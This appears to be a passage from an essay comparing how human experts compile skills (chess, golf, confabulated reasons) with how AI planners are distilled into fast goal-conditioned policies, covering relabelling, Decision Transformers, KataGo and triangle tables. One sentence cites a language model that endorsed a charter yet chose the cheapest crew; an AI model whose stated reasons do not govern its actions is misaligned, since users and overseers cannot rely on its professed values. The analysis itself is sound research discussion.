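Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to the effect. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually shifted away from it. Familiarity may therefore stop people from looking for a better move when the first one is good enough, but they still check whether the familiar move is a disaster. This check keeps the practised response tied to the person's goal, at least when the harm from a mistake is large and easy to see.

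### Skilled golfers forget their putts

In *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001), Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked golfers of different skill to describe putting. Experts described the steps of a typical putt in more detail than novices did, but remembered less about the particular putt they had just made. Beilock and Carr call this *expertise-induced amnesia*. They think experts don't form detailed memories of the individual steps because they don't pay attention to them. When the experts had to use an oddly shaped and weighted putter, which disrupted their usual stroke, they remembered more.

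Logan's theory suggests another explanation for poor memory of automatic actions. An expert has made thousands of similar putts and may have trouble recalling any particular one. The strange putter would then help because it makes the putt distinctive. In either case, forgetting the steps of a putt does not show that the golfer made it without a reason. A golfer may think carefully about the slope and distance, then leave the stroke itself to habit.

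Trying to put a skill into words can even impair it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson taught people an unusual putting task, then asked some to describe what they had done and gave others an unrelated verbal task. When they putted again, the more skilled golfers who had described their actions took longer to return to their earlier standard than those who had done the unrelated task. Their skill did not seem to depend on the kind of description they could give.

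### Reasons that people make up

People also give reasons for their behaviour that can't be the real ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a shop display of four pairs of nylon stockings. Passers-by said which pair was best and why. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. The pairs were identical, so any difference in quality that people cited did not exist.

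Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, people give one that seems plausible, which may happen to be right. Such explanations are called *confabulated reasons*, and the people who give them are usually sincere.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never clearly defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed one of the related studies and found that people did have some access to the causes of their judgements. Asking when people can report their reasons may therefore be more useful than asking whether they can. Timing matters because people who explain themselves after a task often forget or invent parts of what they thought. For this reason, participants in the chess and geometry studies are often asked to think aloud as they work.

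### Not saying a reason and not acting on it

These findings concern two different losses: a person may become unable to state a reason that still guides an action, or the reason may stop guiding the action even though the person still states it.

Anderson mentions people who can dial a familiar phone number but can no longer say what it is. They still dial it only when they want to reach the person whose number it is. Similarly, a skilled golfer may be unable to explain how hard to hit the ball on a slope, but still hit it harder when the slope is steeper. In both cases, the action changes with the circumstances that justify it.

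In one of Logan's examples, a driver sets off for a restaurant with a guest, gets absorbed in conversation, and arrives at the office instead. At any point on the way, the driver could have correctly said that they were going to dinner, but was following the practised route out of habit.

We can test whether a reason still governs a practised action the same way we test a compiled policy, by changing the facts behind the reason and seeing whether the action changes. The person's own explanation doesn't settle the question, because a golfer may adjust a putt without being able to explain it, while a driver who can explain the journey may carry on as before. The language model that endorsed a charter and then chose the cheapest crew failed the test like the driver.

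The driver's mistake also doesn't prove that practised actions are beyond control, since the driver could have turned round at once if someone had pointed it out. Logan notes that skilled speakers and typists can often stop within a syllable or a keystroke of noticing an error. In his view, people use automatic processes to pursue their goals, and the speed of these processes makes them only somewhat harder to control.

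### Experts plan more as well

If practice only replaced planning with habit, experts would plan less than beginners. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. The game is simple enough to model but complex enough that players benefit from looking several moves ahead.

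The researchers fitted a computer model to players' choices and used it to estimate how far ahead each player looked. The model searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row with a free square next to them. Stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. Planning depth can't be observed directly, so these are estimates from the model, but the model also helped to predict players' response times and eye movements.

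Practice also improved pattern recognition. Experts remembered positions more accurately, and SciTechDaily reports that planning improved because people recognised patterns faster and more accurately. Pattern recognition and planning can therefore support each other, as policy and search do in expert iteration.

An expert's first idea may be much better than a novice's, but experts also improve on their first ideas by taking time to think. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, gave chess players tactical problems with a clear best move. They used a chess program to compare the move each player first preferred with the one they chose after thinking. Both experts and weaker players chose significantly better moves after thinking, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

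Calculation helps in tactical problems, so deliberation might help less in quiet positions where several moves are good. Chess players spend more time on positions where further thought would improve their choice, and stronger players do this more.

### Where the comparison with networks holds

In Anderson's account, practice merges rules and drops the intermediate goals and checks, much as AlphaZero's training targets leave out the search tree. In Logan's account, people retrieve stored answers, which is closer to using a lookup table. Both people and networks can keep giving a practised response after conditions change and it is no longer the best choice.

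The comparison fails when the practised response stops working, because people normally keep the slower method alongside the fast one. The volunteers in the alphabet experiment went back to counting as soon as they met unfamiliar letters, and the chess experts rejected a familiar move when it was a blunder. A cloned chess policy has no slower method for games where the pieces start on unfamiliar squares, unless its developers supply one, as AlphaZero's developers did by keeping the search.

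People don't always use the slower method when they should, because they first have to notice that something is wrong. A formula that gives the right answer in too many steps produces no error to notice. Compiling a skill does not by itself erase the knowledge behind it, but people can lose the slower method through disuse, as Anderson thinks happens to people who forget a phone number they can still dial.

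People also compile a skill while using it, and can keep checking the results against the original goal. A network trained on a fixed archive of a planner's choices can't do this, because it doesn't take the actions or get feedback on their results during training. Expert iteration is closer to human practice in this respect, but the trainer decides when the search stops correcting the network, whereas a person can start deliberating again mid-task.

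## Can a fast policy keep its goal as an input?

A fast policy can take its goal as an input and then pursue different goals without search or retraining. This works only if training pairs the same situations with different goals, and even then some networks ignore the goal input. A policy that does follow it may still not compute why an action serves the goal, and it cannot detect when the goal is no longer worth pursuing.

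### One goal or many

A *goal-conditioned policy* π(a | s, g) gives the probability of each action *a* in situation *s* when the goal is *g*. To distil a planner into one, a trainer runs the planner on many combinations of situation and goal, records the action a* it chooses, and lowers the average of

−log π(a* | s, g)

The loss for a single-goal policy is the same formula with *g* removed. Suppose that at a fork the planner turns left for half the goals in the data and right for the other half. A policy that doesn't take the goal as an input does best by giving each turn a probability of 50%, which leaves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A policy that does take the goal as an input can bring the loss to zero. But if the goal is the same in every example, both policies can reach zero, and training does nothing to make the network use *g*.

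In *Reducing the Planning Horizon through Reinforcement Learning*, Dunbar, Rosman and colleagues (2023) compile a planner for a single task, which the agent repeats from different starting points. The agent follows the planner at first and learns a value for each action in each state. Once its preferences in a state have stopped changing, it counts the state as learnt and stops planning there. The planner then only has to find a route to the goal or to any learnt state, so it searches less as more states are learnt.

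These learned values do not take the goal as an input. If someone gave the planner a new goal but kept the learned states, the planner could lead the agent to one of those states, where the policy would take over and direct the agent to the old goal.

### Reusing a path that missed

Training a policy for many goals requires successful examples for each, but an untrained agent rarely succeeds. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects. The reward showed only whether the arm had completed the task, so an arm that always missed would learn almost nothing from it. The paper therefore used *relabelling*, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach the place where it ended. The trained policies also worked on a physical robot.

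Andrychowicz's group used the relabelled attempts to learn how good each action is for each goal. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, imitated the attempts instead. Their agent tries to reach various goals, relabels its paths, trains on them with the imitation loss above, then repeats this with the new policy.

Suppose a robot on a grid starts at A1 and has four steps to reach C3, which is two squares to the right and two up. It moves right, right, up and right, and ends at D2.

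| Step | Position | Move | Goal it was given | Goal after relabelling | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Right | C3 | D2 | 4 |
| 2 | B1 | Right | C3 | D2 | 3 |
| 3 | C1 | Up | C3 | D2 | 2 |
| 4 | C2 | Right | C3 | D2 | 1 |

The path also passed through C2, so the first move is a correct example of how to get from A1 to C2 in three steps. If every later square counts as a possible goal, four moves give ten examples. Some methods use only a subset of these; *GCHR* (2025) mentions taking the final state or a random later one as the new goal.

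Ghosh and colleagues give their policy the number of steps left as another input, and it succeeds if it is at the goal when time runs out. A wandering path is therefore still a correct example, though it would be a bad one if the aim were to arrive as soon as possible.

They also prove that if the environment is deterministic and the training data include every possible action, a policy that perfectly imitates the relabelled paths reaches its goals as reliably as any policy can. If its action probabilities are off by at most ε, its success rate falls by less than ε times the number of steps. With an error of 1%, this guarantee limits the loss to less than 4 percentage points over four steps, but allows a loss of almost 50 points over 50 steps.

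### Distilling a planner's waypoints

Relabelling needs no planner, but it is slow when the goal is far away. *Imitating Graph-Based Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) starts from a system that combines relabelling with a planner. The planner picks landmarks from the places the agent has visited, estimates how many steps separate them, and finds the shortest route through them to the goal. The policy then receives the next landmark as its goal, because a nearby goal is easier to reach.

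Earlier systems of this kind used the planned route only to guide the agent while it acted. Kim and colleagues also use it in training. If the best route to a distant goal passes through a landmark, the best action now is the same for both, so they add the loss

1/(N − 1) × Σ ‖π(s, g) − π(s, l_k)‖²

Here *g* is the final goal, l₂ to l_N are the landmarks still ahead on the planned route, and π gives a single action, such as a set of forces on a robot's joints. The loss treats the actions for the landmarks as fixed, so it pulls the action for the final goal towards them. The method also lets the agent skip landmarks at random, more often when the actions for the landmarks and the final goal already agree.

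Kim and colleagues tested this on a point moving through a maze, a robot arm that reaches or pushes, and a simulated four-legged robot in mazes of several shapes. In a large U-shaped maze, the four-legged robot reached its goal in 57.41% of attempts after a million training steps, versus 19.08% for the same system without the additions. Relabelling without a planner never succeeded there. The skipping helped in the point maze and the pushing task but made little difference for the four-legged robot in an L-shaped maze.

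The planner was still running in those tests. In a smaller U-shaped maze, the researchers removed the planner and gave the policy only the final goal, and the policy could still reach it.

The final goal remains an input and varied at random during training, so this policy has a good chance of changing its behaviour when the goal changes. It is less likely to adapt when the route to the goal has to change. The walls of each maze were fixed, and the robot's inputs describe its own position and movement but include no map, so they would not show that a corridor had been blocked. The planner headed for a landmark because the route went through it, but the loss trains the policy only on the resulting action, not on the reason for it.

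### Asking for a score

A goal can also be an amount of reward. *RvS* (2021) treats policies given a goal state and policies given a desired reward as two versions of one method, which learns from recordings which actions went with which outcomes. The best-known policy given a desired reward is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Decision Transformer* (2021). It predicts the next action from earlier states and actions and from the *return*, the total reward still to come. During training, the return is the reward that the rest of the recorded run received. When the policy acts, the user chooses the return.

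*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for what such a policy learns if it fits the recordings perfectly:

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × f(R | s, a) / f(R | s)

β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent took action *a* in state *s*. The fraction compares how likely the return R was after that action with how likely it was overall, so the policy favours actions that R tended to follow.

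That is a poor guide when luck affects the return. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) give an example with three actions that the recorded agent took equally often. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles. The first gamble returns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The second never returns exactly 1.

Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Half of all the recorded runs earned 1, so the formula gives the gamble a probability of ⅓ × ½ ÷ ½ = ⅓, and the safe action ⅓ × 1 ÷ ½ = ⅔. The policy earns ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17 on average, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes a perfect fit. The policy sometimes gambles because it learned only from the runs that ended well, while a planner would consider all the possible outcomes of the gamble and reject it.

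Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind reliably achieves a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about the chance events along the way. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into groups so that a run's group does not help predict what the environment will do next. In the gambling example, each group could contain all the runs that took the same action, whether they won or lost. The policy then receives the group's average return instead of the single run's return.

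They compared each method's best results on three tasks, where 1 is the highest average score a policy could achieve. CQL learns the values of actions.

| Task | Conditioned on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, opponent plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The same problem affects relabelled paths. If the robot on the grid reached D2 only because it slipped, relabelling still records its move as the way to get there. This is why the stronger guarantee from Ghosh and colleagues requires an environment without randomness.

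### A request that the policy ignores

A return-conditioned policy can also fail to respond to the requested return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested several versions of the Decision Transformer on a range of requested returns, with 30 runs for each. The achieved returns were far from the requested ones throughout, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they hardly changed with the request. The requests had varied in training, so training with varied goals does not guarantee that a network will use them. The network may be able to predict most recorded actions from the earlier states and actions alone, much as the driving network could predict braking from the dashboard light.

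Ordinary testing can fail to show that a policy ignores the return it is asked for. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally request a return above the theoretical maximum, to push the policy towards its best behaviour. A policy that always plays well, whatever the request, would pass such a test.

Yang and Zhang add a penalty during training. They raise or lower the requested return slightly and use a second network to estimate the value of the policy's action before and after the change. If the request and the value move in opposite directions, the loss includes the size of the difference. The penalty brought the results much closer to the requests. They could also make the running robot follow a target speed by changing only the requested return, although they had not trained it for that task.

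The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that ignores the request never moves in the wrong direction and so is never penalized. The penalty corrects wrong responses, but the rest of the training has to make the policy respond to the request in the first place. It also requires goals that can be ranked from lower to higher, which is possible for returns but not for most sets of destinations.

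### One network for many versions of Go

KataGo applies the same idea to Go, where the komi decides which finished boards count as wins. If Black leads by 5 points on the board, White wins by 2.5 points with a komi of 7.5, but Black wins by 1.5 with a komi of 3.5. The best move can therefore depend on the komi even when the stones are in the same places. Wu observes that strong players of many strategy games keep things simple when ahead and look for complications when behind.

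KataGo's network takes as input the komi, the rule on repeated positions, and whether players may make moves that capture their own stones, and all three vary across its self-play games.

- The program picks one of two versions of the repetition rule at random, and allows or forbids self-capture at random.
- In 95% of games the komi comes from a bell curve centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 1. In the other 5%, the standard deviation is 10.
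- Up to half of the games use the full 19×19 board, and the rest use sizes down to 9×9.

KataGo uses one network for different board sizes and rules, whereas almost all other Go programs modelled on AlphaZero fixed both in advance. Wang and colleagues report that later versions of KataGo also vary how the players count the score.

The policy takes the komi and the repetition rule as inputs, so it can respond to changes in both the goal of the game and the means of reaching it. The cloned chess policy had no input indicating that the game was Horde. But Wu's matches against other programs all used a komi of 7.5, so they show that the network plays well at that komi but don't measure how well it adapts to others. The player with more points also wins under every setting, and no input makes losing the goal.

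Part of KataGo's objective stays outside the network. The search maximises the chance of winning plus a smaller bonus that grows with the score margin. The network predicts the chance of winning and the expected final score, and the search applies the weight of the bonus. Someone could change this weight without retraining the network, but the predictions would still describe games between players who used the old weight.

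### Storing the conditions with the plan

Anderson mentioned AI systems that store a plan together with its conditions. The best-known early method is the *triangle table*, which Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972). Their planner, STRIPS, worked from a list of what each action requires and changes. The triangle table is built from this list and records which facts each step needs and whether they come from the starting situation or from an earlier step.

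Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from the store to office 5 through a corridor. For each point in the plan, the table gives the facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to work.

| Next step | What must be true |
|---|---|
| 1. Go to the store | Parcel in the store, gripper empty, corridor open |
| 2. Pick up the parcel | Robot and parcel in the store, gripper empty, corridor open |
| 3. Go to office 5 | Robot holding the parcel, corridor open |
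| 4. Put down the parcel | Robot holding the parcel, robot in office 5 |
| Finished | Parcel in office 5 |

The program that carries out the plan searches the list from the bottom up for the latest point whose conditions all hold. If someone hands the robot the parcel at the start, it skips to step 3. If the parcel is already in office 5, it does nothing. If the parcel is missing, none of the conditions hold and the robot needs a new plan. Fikes and colleagues also replaced particular objects and rooms with variables, so that one stored plan could take any parcel to any office. Compiled plans therefore took the goal as an input long before anyone trained a network to do so.

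But the table keeps only some of the planner's reasons.

| Reason | In the stored plan? | What happens if it no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel is in the store | Yes, as a condition | The robot stops and plans again |
| The parcel should be in office 5 | Yes, as the final condition | Someone can enter another office |
| The corridor is quicker than the lift | No | The robot keeps using the corridor |
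| Ana needs the parcel, and she works in office 5 | No | The robot delivers to an office she has left |

The comparison with the lift is missing from the table because the planner used it to choose between plans, and none of the steps requires it. Ana is missing because the planner had no information about her. If the goal had been "Ana has the parcel", the planner would have used her location, and the table would have listed it as a condition.

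*Explanation-based learning* generalises this idea from plans to proofs. In *Explanation-Based Generalization* (1986), Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli described a program that proves why one example works and keeps only the facts the proof needed. In one case, the program proves that a box is safe on an end table because the box is lighter than the table. It calculates the box's weight as volume times density, and assumes that an end table weighs 5 unless it knows otherwise. The resulting rule allows any object on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. The rule correctly ignores the box's colour, but it compares the box's weight with 5 instead of the table's actual weight, so it would allow a box weighing 4 on an end table weighing 3.

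Soar, a problem-solving system by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, does something similar while it works. When its rules don't determine what to do next, it sets up a subgoal and solves that first. It then traces which earlier facts led to the result and stores a rule, called a *chunk*, that goes straight from those facts to the result. When the same facts come up again, it applies the chunk without setting up the subgoal.

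Chunks can be overgeneral, as Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell described in 1986. Soar's trace left out knowledge that only ranked the options, on the assumption that it affects how quickly Soar finds an answer but not whether the answer is right. If Soar had chosen the corridor because it ranked above the lift, the chunk could recommend the corridor without checking that ranking. The same error could occur if a result depended on something being absent, such as a lift.

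These methods preserve more of the reasons behind a plan than visit counts or recorded actions do, because the program can read its own derivation. They still lose the derivation's unstated assumptions, and someone must write down what every action requires. A network can learn from images or joint positions, where nobody has such a list, but it has to infer those requirements from examples.

### An experiment that would tell

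A goal-conditioned policy may ignore its goal, respond wrongly to a goal unlike those in training, or follow the goal without computing which means will achieve it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing the goal and the means, separately and together.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork. The north road leads to a mill and then, over a bridge, to a church. The south road leads to a depot and, by a longer route, to the church. The robot receives its destination and the state of the bridge as inputs.

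| Destination | Bridge | Planner | Ignores the destination | Ignores the bridge | Goes south whenever the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Open | North | North | North | North |
| Mill | Closed | North | North | North | South |
| Church | Open | North | North | North | North |
| Church | Closed | South | North | North | South |
| Depot | Open | South | North | South | South |
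| Depot | Closed | South | North | South | South |

The policy in the last column responds to both inputs and is right in five of six cases. It fails only on the way to the mill, where the closed bridge doesn't matter. The most informative test is therefore whether closing the bridge changes the robot's choice for the church but not for the mill.

A network could memorise six cases, so the training data should contain many destinations and bridges, with some combinations held back for the test. Researchers can then test the policy on destinations it has never seen. A policy that handles the held-back combinations but sends the robot the wrong way for a new destination has learned to combine goals and means, but only for goals it saw in training.

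A policy could pass all of these tests with a rule such as "if the bridge is closed and the destination is across the river, go south". As with the key and the door, researchers can only tell whether the policy traces the route by changing something inside the network. Suppose the bridge is open and they suppress the activity that represents the robot being on the far bank. A policy that depends on that activity should then turn south for the church but still go north for the mill.

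Even that policy would go to the church only because someone had entered "church". The input could instead name Ana, and a separate input could give her location. Researchers could move her from the mill to the depot and see whether the robot takes a different road.
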